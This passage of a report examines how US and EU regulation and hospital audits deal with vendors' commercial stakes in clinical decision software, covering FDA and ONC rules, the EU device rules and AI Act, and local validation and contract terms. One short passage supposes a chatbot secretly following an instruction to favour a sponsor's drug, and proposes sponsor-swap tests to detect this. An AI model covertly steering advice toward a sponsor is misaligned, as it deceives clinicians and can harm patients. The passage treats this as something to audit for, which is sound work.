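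The exclusion for administrative software probably also covers nH Predict when an insurer uses it to decide how long to pay for a nursing facility, though none of the FDA's examples concerns a coverage decision. UnitedHealth, however, describes the tool as a guide to the support a patient may need, which sounds more like advice about care. If so, nH Predict would have to let nurses and doctors review the basis for its predictions to avoid being classed as a device. But the legal test is how the vendor intends professionals to use the software. An insurer that ordered its case managers to stay within 1% of the prediction would therefore defeat the purpose of independent review without clearly turning the tool into a device.

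The criteria sort software mainly by how well a clinician can check it, so a tool's classification depends little on the vendor's commercial stake. The sepsis alert is the only tool in the table that clearly needs review, and Epic earns nothing from the decisions its score influences.

### What FDA review covers

Some tools with a strong commercial stake, including Viz HCM, dental X-ray software and QuantaFlo, need FDA review because they analyse images or signals. The vendor first states the intended use, meaning what the device is for, who will use it and on which patients. The FDA then assesses whether the evidence shows that the device is safe and performs well enough for that use. Most vendors only have to show that their product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, but the riskiest devices need full approval. Viz HCM was a new kind of device with moderate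 risk, so it went through De Novo classification.

When the FDA reviewed Viz HCM, it weighed the tool's accuracy against the risk of follow-up tests. Viz.ai's deal with Bristol Myers Squibb was already public, but it wasn't relevant to either factor.

FDA review is more likely to catch a vendor that exaggerates its tool's accuracy than one that chooses a threshold for commercial reasons. If a vendor lowered a threshold from 10% to 5% to sell more treatment, the FDA would see that the tool found more disease and raised more false alarms. It might reasonably accept that trade-off if follow-up was safe, and it would have no particular reason to ask who preferred the lower threshold.

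The FDA requires applicants to disclose certain financial interests of the researchers who ran their clinical studies. This helps it judge whether the data are biased, but the disclosure doesn't cover how the vendor will earn money from the product. After a device goes on sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve it. Overtreatment will rarely lead to such a report. For example, if software correctly outlines early decay and a dentist drills a tooth that fluoride could have saved, the software has not malfunctioned. The FDA's review also doesn't cover what a customer does with a correct result, such as using a QuantaFlo test to claim higher payments from Medicare.

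### HTI-1 and the question of who paid

ONC came closer to asking vendors about money. In its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) revised its certification program's requirements for decision support so that users could judge the algorithms in their record software. The program is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

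From January 2025, vendors of certified records had to show users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended patients, known risks, training data, performance and monitoring plan. Vendors also had to manage the risks of these tools. People often call such a list a model card or compare it to a nutrition label.

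Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement covered only tools supplied as part of certified software. It would have applied to Epic's sepsis score, but not to a separate website such as OpenEvidence or to an insurer's own software. The funding entry was also narrow, covering only the money for developing a tool. For the sepsis score, the entry would presumably have listed Epic, which is accurate. It would not have shown the payments that hospitals received through the Honor Roll, or that a tool's buyer earns more when the tool finds more disease.

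The entry was most useful for sponsored tools, but only if the vendor filled it in honestly. Earlier certification standards already called for health record software to let users look up who had funded a rule-based alert. Practice Fusion's pain alert ran for almost three years while those standards were in force, but doctors couldn't tell that a drug maker had paid for it. A vendor willing to hide a sponsor from doctors may also hide it from the body that certifies its software.

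### HTI-5 and the end of the requirement

In late 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model cards, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule came out on October 26, 2026. It removed only 14 criteria, but it also removed the model cards and, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, the duty to manage the tools' risks. GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* gives the effective date as December 28.

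ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. When it proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), adds that vendors will have more time for their customers' needs and that lower barriers will increase competition. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record vendors, welcomed several of the final changes but did not mention the model cards.

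The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity. This estimate covers every change in the rule, so it is a poor measure of what the model cards cost.

Most people who commented on the removal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the main readers of model cards had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, rather than bedside clinicians. They said a model card gave those staff a record of what the vendor had promised, which they could later compare with what the tool did. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* calls the requirements narrow, but also some of the only federal transparency rules for AI in health care.

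ONC is probably right that few doctors read the cards, since a doctor with a patient waiting won't look up who funded an alert. But this doesn't address the argument about purchasing staff, who might need to read a card only once. ONC also removed the requirement less than two years after it took effect, which left little time for anyone to show that it was useful.

ONC's appeal to other regulators is the weakest part of its case, because neither of the two it cites has taken over the question of who funded a tool. The FDA doesn't review non-device CDS, and in January it reduced its oversight of drug recommendations and risk scores. The discrimination rule protects patients from unequal treatment on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, so a tool that led doctors to overtreat every group equally would not break it.

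### Which commercial stakes the rules reach

Once HTI-5 takes effect, federal law will reveal few vendors' commercial stakes to the people who use their software. Drug and device makers must report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals in a public database, Open Payments, but it doesn't cover payments to software companies, so Purdue's $959,700 would not have appeared there. The public knows about Viz.ai's deal with Bristol Myers Squibb because the companies announced it, and about the payment formula in WISeR because a government agency wrote it. A hospital can still demand the 31 source attributes in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small practice that uses free software has little power to negotiate.

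Federal law is better at punishing misconduct driven by a commercial stake than at preventing it. The Anti-Kickback Statute covers paid recommendations of products that federal health programs buy, the False Claims Act covers false bills and unsupported diagnoses, and the Federal Trade Commission Act covers paid rankings presented as objective. These laws apply whether or not the software is a device, which is why Practice Fusion could owe $145 million for an alert that would probably have passed the FDA's test. But enforcement is slow and usually requires internal documents or a whistleblower. Kaiser's alleged search for extra diagnoses began in 2009, and the case settled in 2026.

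Other commercial stakes do not by themselves violate federal rules. A scribe vendor may advertise higher revenue as long as the bills are accurate. A drug maker may buy clearly labeled ad space beside an answer if the ad follows the usual drug promotion rules. A dental chain may choose software because it helps sell more fillings. The federal kickback and false-claims laws seldom apply there because patients or private insurers pay for most adult dental work.

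The same is true when the company that pays for care has the stake. UnitedHealth may own the tool that predicts when a patient can leave a nursing facility. Medicare and some states limit how insurers use such tools, but the limits don't stop insurers from profiting from shorter stays. The government itself created the stake in WISeR.

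## What EU device and AI rules ask of vendors

EU device rules do not exempt decision support whose reasoning a clinician can review, so they cover many tools that can skip FDA review. The AI Act adds duties for devices that use AI, but these will not apply until August 2028. Neither the device rules nor the AI Act requires vendors to disclose who gains from the care their software recommends.

### When software counts as a medical device

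The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation. It covers software the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. The intended purpose is the use the manufacturer describes on the label or in the instructions, clinical evaluation or sales material. A vendor therefore can't avoid the regulation by calling its product a reference library in the manual if it advertises the product as an aid to diagnosis.

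The manufacturer first judges whether its software is a device, as Fimea, Finland's medicines regulator, points out. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national representatives, explains how in its non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). Software is not a device if it only stores, sends or looks up information, or if it offers literature or general treatment pathways that don't concern an individual patient. Billing software is not a device either. The harm a mistake could cause does not affect whether software is a device.

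An EHR that only replaces paper files is therefore not a device, but a module inside it can be. One example in the guidance is a score that combines heart rate, blood pressure and other signs to help reduce transfers to intensive care. Epic's sepsis score does something similar.

The boundary is less clear for tools that answer questions from the literature. Under a May 2025 draft of the Medical Device Coordination Group's revised *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), a search no longer counts as simple retrieval if it uses natural language processing and contributes to a medical purpose. That wording could bring a tool such as OpenEvidence under the device rules when a doctor asks which drug suits a particular patient. Sobande's *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (2025) found clarifications but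 no substantive changes in the final revision, published that June.

### The Snitem ruling on prescribing software

France once came close to regulating commercial stakes directly. A November 2014 decree required software that helped doctors prescribe drugs to be certified from January 2015. To be certified, the software had to be free of advertising, let doctors prescribe by generic name, and show who had developed it and who had funded its development. Under these rules, Practice Fusion would presumably have had to disclose that a drug maker had funded its pain alert.

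Philips France and Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, challenged the decree. They argued that some prescribing software is a medical device, and that a device with a CE mark, which shows it meets EU requirements, can be sold anywhere in the EU. France's highest administrative court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such software was a medical device.

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) held that a device does not have to act directly on the body. Software that checks a patient's data against the drugs a doctor is considering, to detect interactions or excessive doses, has a medical purpose and is a device for that function, but software that only stores records or shows a drug's generic name is not. Once a function has the CE mark, the product can circulate in the EU without any additional procedure, "such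 as a new certification". The court was interpreting an older directive, but the current regulation uses much the same definition and adds prediction and prognosis to it.

The ruling makes sense for trade, because needing a separate certificate in each country would be a heavy burden, especially for a small vendor. But it also stopped France from requiring its own certificate for CE-marked functions, and the EU rules for those functions do not ban advertising or address how the software is funded. National governments still control how they organise and finance health care, so a government might be able to favour ad-free software when it decides what to pay for, though the ruling did not cover that approach.

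### Risk classes under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm that a decision based on it could cause. The 2019 guidance gives examples.

| Class | When software belongs to it | Example | Outside review before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No higher class applies | An app that calculates a woman's fertile days to help her conceive | Normally none |
| IIa | It informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a patient with a BRCA gene mutation | Audit of the company, plus documents for a sample of its devices |
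| IIb | Such a decision could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery | Software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms | Same as for IIa, with closer sampling |
| III | Such a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images to guide treatment | Audit of the company, plus documents for every device |

The guidance considers both how ill the patient is and how far the software determines the decision. The chemotherapy tool is in class IIa only, because it informs a doctor who makes the choice. A literal reading of Rule 11 could put it in class III, since a bad choice of chemotherapy can kill the patient.

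Practice Fusion's pain alert would probably have been in class IIa too, because it left the choice of treatment to the doctor. The company could have argued that the menu was a general treatment pathway, since every doctor saw the same options, but the patient-specific triggers weaken that argument.

### Review by notified bodies

For class IIa and above, a notified body must assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities have approved for this work. The manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. The notified body audits how the company designs and tests its products, and reviews the clinical evidence, the balance of benefit and risk, and the plan for monitoring.

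For class IIa devices, a notified body initially has to examine the documents for only one representative device in each category, and it examines further samples later. If Practice Fusion had registered its fourteen sponsored alerts as separate devices in one category, a notified body could have certified all of them after reading the documents for one.

A notified body has a commercial interest of its own, because a strict one may lose customers. The European Parliament and Council included several safeguards against this:

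- A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must declare earlier refusals.
- Reviewers must be free of financial pressure, and a lead auditor should normally spend no more than three years in a row on one manufacturer.
- The notified body must audit the company at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least every five years.

A shortage of notified bodies may also reduce the pressure on them to please customers, since a body with a waiting list can easily replace a customer it loses. But the shortage has delayed reviews. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* notes that the EU has extended the regulation's transition periods several times because notified bodies lacked capacity. Software that entered the market under the older rules on the manufacturer's own declaration can, under certain conditions, stay on sale until the end of 2028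 without a notified body's certificate.

A notified body that examined the pain alert would have had a fair chance of finding its medical faults. The manufacturer has to show a clinical benefit and consider alternative treatments, so a reviewer could have compared the alert's menu with opioid guidelines. But the manufacturer would not have had to mention the sponsor. If the menu had followed the guidelines, the reviewer would have had no reason to refuse a certificate because of the sponsor's payment.

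### Monitoring after sale

Manufacturers must keep collecting data on how their devices perform and use it to update their assessment of benefits and risks. They must update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for higher classes. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient dies.

An incident can involve either a malfunction or misleading information from the manufacturer, and the harm can be indirect. This definition is broad enough to include an overdose that followed a bad treatment suggestion, but someone would first have to connect the two.

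The duty to analyse data across many patients is more promising. If the pain alert had been a certified device in the EU, Practice Fusion would have had to consider whether the shift towards extended-release opioids was evidence of harm. But the company would have written that assessment itself, and for a class IIa device it would have had to make the safety report available only to the notified body and, on request, to the authorities.

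### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs a notified body's review, which generally means class IIa or above. The manufacturer must then manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must give users instructions that explain the system's accuracy and limits, and design the system so that a person can overrule it and stay alert to automation bias.

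The data requirements are probably the most useful addition. A manufacturer has to document where its training data came from, check them for bias and state what they are supposed to measure. Under these rules, Epic would have had to state that its first sepsis model used hospital bills to identify the disease. A reviewer might have questioned that choice before hospitals adopted the model.

None of these duties concerns the vendor's income. The Act also doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. The pain alert compared pain scores with fixed cut-offs, so it would probably not have counted as AI.

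The high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then won't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. This exemption could give a vendor a reason to keep an old model that it should replace.

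The duties begin earlier for stand-alone high-risk systems, on December 2, 2027. Such systems include AI that public authorities, or companies working for them, use to decide who is eligible for public health services. A European version of WISeR would probably qualify even if its software were not a medical device. The company running it would have to manage the system's risks and allow human oversight, but the Act would not stop the government from paying the company a share of the savings from denials.

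### The Commission's proposal to revise the device rules

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro*, published on December 16, 2025, would have removed medical devices from most of the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk duties would then have applied only if the Commission adopted a further legal act. The law firm suggests that those duties add little to safety because device law already covers medical software. This argument is reasonable for risk management, which both laws require, but weaker for training data, which the Medical Device Regulation doesn't address in the same detail.

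The European Parliament backed the removal by a large majority in March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. But in May, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed to keep medical devices fully within the AI Act, as Gleiss Lutz reports.

The proposal would also change Rule 11. A Commission official said the aim is to match software classes more closely to clinical risk, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects some software to move into a lower class and no longer need a notified body. LexBlog says this could also reduce the AI Act's reach, because the high-risk duties depend on notified body review. In *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, Solicitors Journal expects much less change and says the new wording mostly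 confirms that almost all medical device software belongs in class IIa or higher.

The disagreement matters most for treatment menus and ranked lists, which are now in the lowest class that normally requires outside review. If they moved to class I, a vendor with a sponsor could declare its own menu compliant. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the proposal in March as still going through Parliament. LexBlog did not expect any changes to take effect before the end of 2026.

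### Three bans that could apply to a sponsored menu

The Medical Device Regulation bans claims and images that may mislead users or patients about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance. If Practice Fusion had told European doctors that its menu followed opioid guidelines, it would probably have broken this ban. Even without such a claim, a regulator could argue that the company had misled doctors about the device's purpose by presenting a sales tool as medical advice. But the ban doesn't mention hidden funding, and the regulator would probably have needed the company's internal emails to prove its case.

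The EU's medicines law, Directive 2001/83/EC, bans companies promoting a medicine from giving or offering doctors money, gifts or benefits in kind, unless these are inexpensive and relevant to medical practice. This ban would probably not have covered Purdue's payment, which went to the software company rather than to doctors. The sponsorship may have helped to keep the record system free, which is arguably a valuable benefit, but doctors received it whether or not they prescribed Purdue's drugs. The US Anti-Kickback Statute is broader because it covers payments to anyone for recommending a product.

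The directive's advertising rules fit the pain alert better than its ban on inducements does. They cover activities designed to promote the prescribing of medicines, and require advertisements to agree with the approved product information and encourage rational use. In Damgaard (2009), the Court of Justice held that even information from an independent third party can count as advertising. An alert that a drug maker paid for and helped to design seems more likely to count. The main difficulty is that the menu named a type of opioid but no brand, so a national court might not regard it as an advertisement for a particular medicine.

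The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban can protect a patient whose doctor was misled, because the person harmed doesn't have to be the person deceived. But it probably would not have covered the pain alert, which was not AI as the Act defines it.

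The Act's ban on harmful manipulation would be more likely to cover a chatbot that secretly followed an instruction to favour a sponsor's drug. But if the chatbot steered a doctor from one acceptable drug to another, as the advertisements in the Mount Sinai experiment mostly did, the harm to the patient might be too small for the ban to apply. According to the Act's preamble, lawful advertising is also not in itself harmful manipulation, so the outcome could depend on medicines law.

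### Comparison with the US

The EU requires outside review for more decision support software than the US does, probably including sponsored treatment menus like Practice Fusion's. But reviewers in both places assess whether the software is safe and works as intended, not who profits when clinicians follow its advice.

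## How hospitals audit the models they buy

Hospitals can ask vendors the questions about money that regulators leave out. They can also do local validation, which means running a purchased model on their own patients and comparing its output with outcomes the hospital has defined. Most hospitals that use predictive models do some of this, but they check for inaccuracy and bias, and neither check would reveal that a vendor had chosen a threshold to sell more treatment.

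### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues published the first national figures on hospitals' testing of predictive models in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to the university. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

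According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), 65.6% of hospitals with models tested most or all of them for accuracy in 2024, 52.9% tested most or all for bias, and 53.3% monitored most or all after launch. About a third did none of the three for most of their models. A looser count, which includes hospitals that checked only a few of their models but leaves out those whose models run outside the EHR, gives 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring.

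All these figures come from hospitals' own answers, and only about half of hospitals responded in 2024. "Tested for accuracy" could mean anything from a year-long study to a look at the vendor's dashboard.

Testing may since have fallen behind adoption. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, but they give no testing figures. In the 2024 data, 61% of hospitals that consistently did just one of the three checks used generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three, so some of the most careful hospitals were apparently waiting to adopt it.

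### Why smaller hospitals test less

Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test their models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. So were hospitals that had built their own models. But 79% of hospitals with models had some from their EHR vendor, MedTech Dive reports. Hospitals therefore seem to test least when they rely on models built by others, which are the ones whose vendors may have a commercial stake in treatment.

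Money and staff explain part of the gap. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that researchers most often mentioned poor data and small numbers of patients, followed by a lack of data scientists at rural hospitals.

Small hospitals have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely, and more money would not fix that. If a hospital treats 50 patients with sepsis in a year and a model flags 30 of them, its sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%. That range is too wide for the hospital to tell a mediocre model from a good one. A hospital with 2,500 cases could estimate the same figure to within two percentage points. Checking subgroups is even harder, because a small hospital may have only five or ten cases in each.

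Small hospitals could pool their results or rely on a larger neighbour with similar patients. Pooling works only if the hospitals define the outcome the same way and run the same version of the model. In an abstract for the *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference*, Nong and colleagues describe one form of help, a Minnesota hub that does research and compiles resources for health systems across the state.

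### Before the purchase

*AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of diagnostic and predictive tools, advises hospitals to treat adoption as a change in how they deliver care, and to start from a specific clinical problem instead of from whatever model is on sale. It also recommends asking for evidence from settings like the hospital's own. A hospital that is worried about a commercial stake needs to add questions about money. A reasonable list would be:

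- On which patients did the developer train and test the model, and how do they differ from the hospital's?
- What exactly does the model predict, and where did the outcome labels come from?
- Who will act on the output, and do they have time?
- Who chose the threshold, the wording and the order of the options?
- Who paid for the tool, and what do the vendor, its owner and its sponsors earn when clinicians follow the advice?

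The last question matters more now that federal rules will no longer require vendors of certified records to disclose who funded a predictive tool.

Hospitals often don't audit the models they buy. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter of a handbook on AI governance, credits Cleveland Clinic's results with a sepsis tool to rigorous local validation and sustained monitoring. It says hospitals more commonly rely on the vendor's accuracy figures until patients' outcomes expose a problem.

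### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the model scores real patients as their data arrive, but clinicians don't see the scores. The hospital later compares them with what happened to the patients. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models for surgical patients, lists what a silent trial can test before the output influences care, including whether the data are available in time, how many alerts staff would get and how well the model predicts on live data.

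Testing a model on old records can miss timing problems. A laboratory result with a 9 a.m. timestamp may not have reached the record until 11 a.m., and coders may have added a diagnosis after the patient went home. A model that had these facts in the old data won't have them at the bedside.

The silent trial is also the last chance to measure the model's accuracy before its alerts can affect care. Once alerts are on, a nurse may treat an infection so early that the patient never develops sepsis, and the alert then looks like a false alarm in the records. A silent trial can't show whether clinicians will follow the alerts, or whether patients will be better off if they do.

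Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, runs a program called ABCDS Oversight that registers algorithms that influence care and takes them through development, silent evaluation, a limited test of effectiveness and general use. The team behind a model has to present evidence at a checkpoint before the model can move to the next stage. This makes it harder for a pilot to become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

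### Outcomes, thresholds and subgroups

The hospital's own clinicians should define the outcome, preferably before they see the vendor's results. For sepsis, they might have two doctors review a sample of charts and record when each patient first needed treatment. The definition can decide the result of the audit, as it did when the Michigan researchers and Epic reached different conclusions about the same sepsis score.

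Hospitals should also choose the alert threshold based on how many alerts staff have time to assess. If a threshold produces 40 alerts a day and the response team can assess 15, staff will ignore most of them. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a 2026 review, recommends measuring false alarms, warning time and clinicians' responses as well as the AUC.

The hospital next has to compare sensitivity, PPV and calibration in each subgroup, because a model can have the same AUC for men and women but miss a larger share of sick women than of sick men at the chosen threshold. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) offers a structured way to do this and applies it to models that predict readmission. When the developer has a commercial stake in treatment, the hospital should add insurance type to the usual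 groups of age, sex and race, because income per patient often depends on it.

### Tools that vendors supply

Some vendors now provide software for checking their own models. In 2024 Epic released a free, open-source program called seismometer, which uses a hospital's own data to show how a model performs at different thresholds and in different groups of patients. Hospitals can also use it on models from other developers.

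A vendor's validation tool is useful to a hospital with one analyst. But the vendor has chosen which measures appear first, and a hospital that also accepts the vendor's outcome label may just reproduce the vendor's result. Epic's first sepsis model would have looked good in any validation program that used billing codes as the label. The hospital should therefore supply its own outcome data, even if it uses the vendor's tool for the calculations.

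### Monitoring and switching off

A model can get worse without any change to its code. The patient population changes, doctors adopt new treatments, and a laboratory may rename a test, which can stop its results from reaching the model. *The HALO Model*, a paper on AI governance, observes that developers often validate a model once on old data and that many health systems lack the means to monitor it afterwards.

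Accuracy also varies by chance, so a hospital has to decide in advance how large a drop matters. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC stayed near 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across the four quarters of that period. A hospital that looked only at the worst quarter might have switched the model off unnecessarily.

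Monitoring should cover orders and bills as well as accuracy. If scans or prescriptions rise in the month after an update but the patient mix stays the same, the hospital should ask the vendor what changed.

Switching off a model is easier if the hospital has already named who can do it and written down the grounds, such as a positive predictive value (PPV) below an agreed level for two months. Staff also need a fallback, because after years with an alert they may have stopped doing the checks it replaced. Hospitals can be slow to retire a model even when it has a better replacement. For example, many organisations were still running Epic's old sepsis score in 2025.

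### Four tests for a commercial stake

A hospital can compare the vendor's treatment threshold with one its own clinicians calculate. The clinicians write down the benefit and harm of treatment and work out a threshold from them without knowing the vendor's. If they arrive at 10% and the vendor recommends 5%, the hospital examines the patients who score between 5% and 10%, because only their treatment depends on which threshold is used. A difference does not prove bad faith, but it gives the hospital a specific question to ask the vendor and a list of charts to review.

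To test whether a tool that uses a language model favors sponsored drugs, a hospital can prepare 50 patient cases in which two drugs are equally suitable and run each case many times, changing only which drug has a sponsor. If the tool tends to recommend whichever drug is sponsored, the medical facts can't be the reason. The Mount Sinai and flight-booking experiments used much the same logic. The hospital would need a test copy of the product that lets it change the sponsor, and the vendor may refuse to supply one. The test would also have missed the Practice Fusion alert, because its menu listed no brands.

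The hospital groups patients by a measure of need that doesn't come from bills, such as symptoms and laboratory results. To see whether profit affects the tool's recommendations, it then checks whether the tool recommends more treatment for patients in the same group whose insurers pay more. In the best-known precedent, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that an algorithm for selecting patients for extra care gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* attributes the error to the algorithm's use of costs. Less had been spent on Black patients' care, so a model that predicted spending scored them as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from about 18% to 47%.

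That algorithm's results tracked money though no one had intended it, so a positive result in this test doesn't prove intent. Insurance type is also related to age, income and earlier access to care, which a measure of need may not fully capture. A difference between insurance types is a reason to examine the model's inputs.

In a **randomised trial**, the hospital turns the tool on for a random half of its doctors, then compares orders, bills and patients' outcomes between the two halves. This measures the tool's effect on care, whatever the vendor intended. It is the strongest of the four tests and works even if the vendor keeps the model secret. Randomising by doctor is usually better than randomising by patient, because a doctor who sees the advice for one patient may remember it when treating the next.

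Hospitals and researchers already use parts of each test, but apparently no hospital has published an audit that combines them to look for a vendor's commercial stake.

| Test | Published practice | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Researchers use clinicians' values and net benefit to choose a threshold | Using a gap between the vendor's threshold and the clinicians' to look for a stake |
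| Sponsor swap | Researchers have run it on general-purpose language models | Hospitals running it on a clinical product before they buy |
| Equal need | Researchers have compared equally sick patients of different races | Comparing equally sick patients who bring in different amounts of money |
| Random switching | Some hospitals randomise alerts to see which ones improve care | Including bills and the sponsor's sales among the results |

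Random switching is the audit method closest to routine use. NYU Langone Health in New York reported in 2019 that it had completed ten quick randomised projects in a year, including some on the wording of alerts.

### A random test with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital system buys a tool that suggests treatment for back pain, and the vendor's owner also makes a device used in spinal injections. The system turns the tool on for a randomly chosen 50 of its 100 doctors who treat back pain, and each group of 50 sees 10,000 patients in six months. The numbers are invented.

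| | Tool off | Tool on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| Patients who had an injection | 800 | 1,100 | +300 |
| Average bill per patient | $420 | $465 | +$45 |
| Patients with clearly less pain after three months | 5,200 | 5,210 | +10 |

The tool led to 300 more injections and $450,000 more in bills, but only ten more patients had clearly less pain, which suggests overtreatment.

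The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence about orders. Assuming patients are independent, the 95% confidence interval for extra injections runs from about 220 to 380, so the tool almost certainly increased them. The interval for pain relief runs from about 130 fewer patients with relief to 150 more, so half of the extra injections could still have worked. The true intervals are wider because patients of the same doctor resemble one another. This kind of audit will usually detect a change in orders long before a change in health.

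The hospital could learn more without waiting years by having specialists review the injected patients' charts, with each patient's group hidden. Suppose the specialists judge that 720 of the 800 injections in the first group were appropriate, and 825 of the 1,100 in the second.

| | Tool off | Tool on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate injections | 720 | 825 | +105 |
| Inappropriate injections | 80 | 275 | +195 |

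The tool would then have corrected some undertreatment but caused a larger amount of overtreatment. The hospital might sensibly raise the threshold and repeat the trial. If the vendor refused to allow the new threshold, that would also be informative, though the vendor might have a technical reason.

The trial would not show why the tool favours injections, because an honest developer could get the same results if the training records came from a clinic that gave too many.

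### What to put in the contract

Most of these tests depend on rights that a hospital has to secure before it signs.

Funding disclosure should cover more than the cost of development. A useful contract clause would require the vendor to list every company that pays for content, placement or data, state whether its own income depends on what clinicians order, and report changes within a fixed time. If the vendor hid a sponsor, the hospital could then end the contract without proving that any patient was harmed.

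Other hospitals can learn from an audit if the hospital that ran it has the right to publish the results. Federal certification rules bar vendors of certified health record software from stopping customers from discussing topics such as safety and usability, with exceptions that protect intellectual property. These rules don't cover a company that sells only a stand-alone tool, so a hospital buying from one needs a contract that includes the right to publish.

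The hospital also needs notice of updates, because an audit applies only to the version tested. In *'AI is a living organism'* (Dyrda, 2026), medical informatics chiefs at Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins discuss what vendors owe hospitals after launch. A strong contract clause would let the hospital run each new version silently before clinicians see it, and return to the old one if the new one does worse. Vendors that host one model for all their customers may find this expensive, and a hospital that delays every update may also delay a safety fix.

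Liability is the hardest term to negotiate. In *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff warns that vendors may resist broad indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's legal losses, and advises that the clause expressly cover claims arising from algorithmic bias. *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (Silvertooth, 2026), a physician's opinion piece, opens with clicking "I agree" on an update to a clinical tool and objects to terms that make the clinician answer for the model's mistakes.

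### Guidance and error reports

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The guidance's seven parts cover governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital can't lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

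The guidance gives smaller hospitals a recognised outline for an oversight program. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) offers similar advice, starting with a multidisciplinary oversight group. None of the seven parts of the Joint Commission's guidance covers how a vendor earns its money. CHAI's model card template comes closer, with an entry for the source of funding, but the vendor fills it in.

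ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, collects reports of errors and near misses from healthcare providers. In August 2026 it opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Shared reports can reveal a fault that each hospital has seen only once. Like device makers' reports to the FDA, they will rarely reveal overtreatment. They also don't show how often a tool is wrong, because providers don't report the cases where it worked.

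### Who is liable when the advice harms a patient

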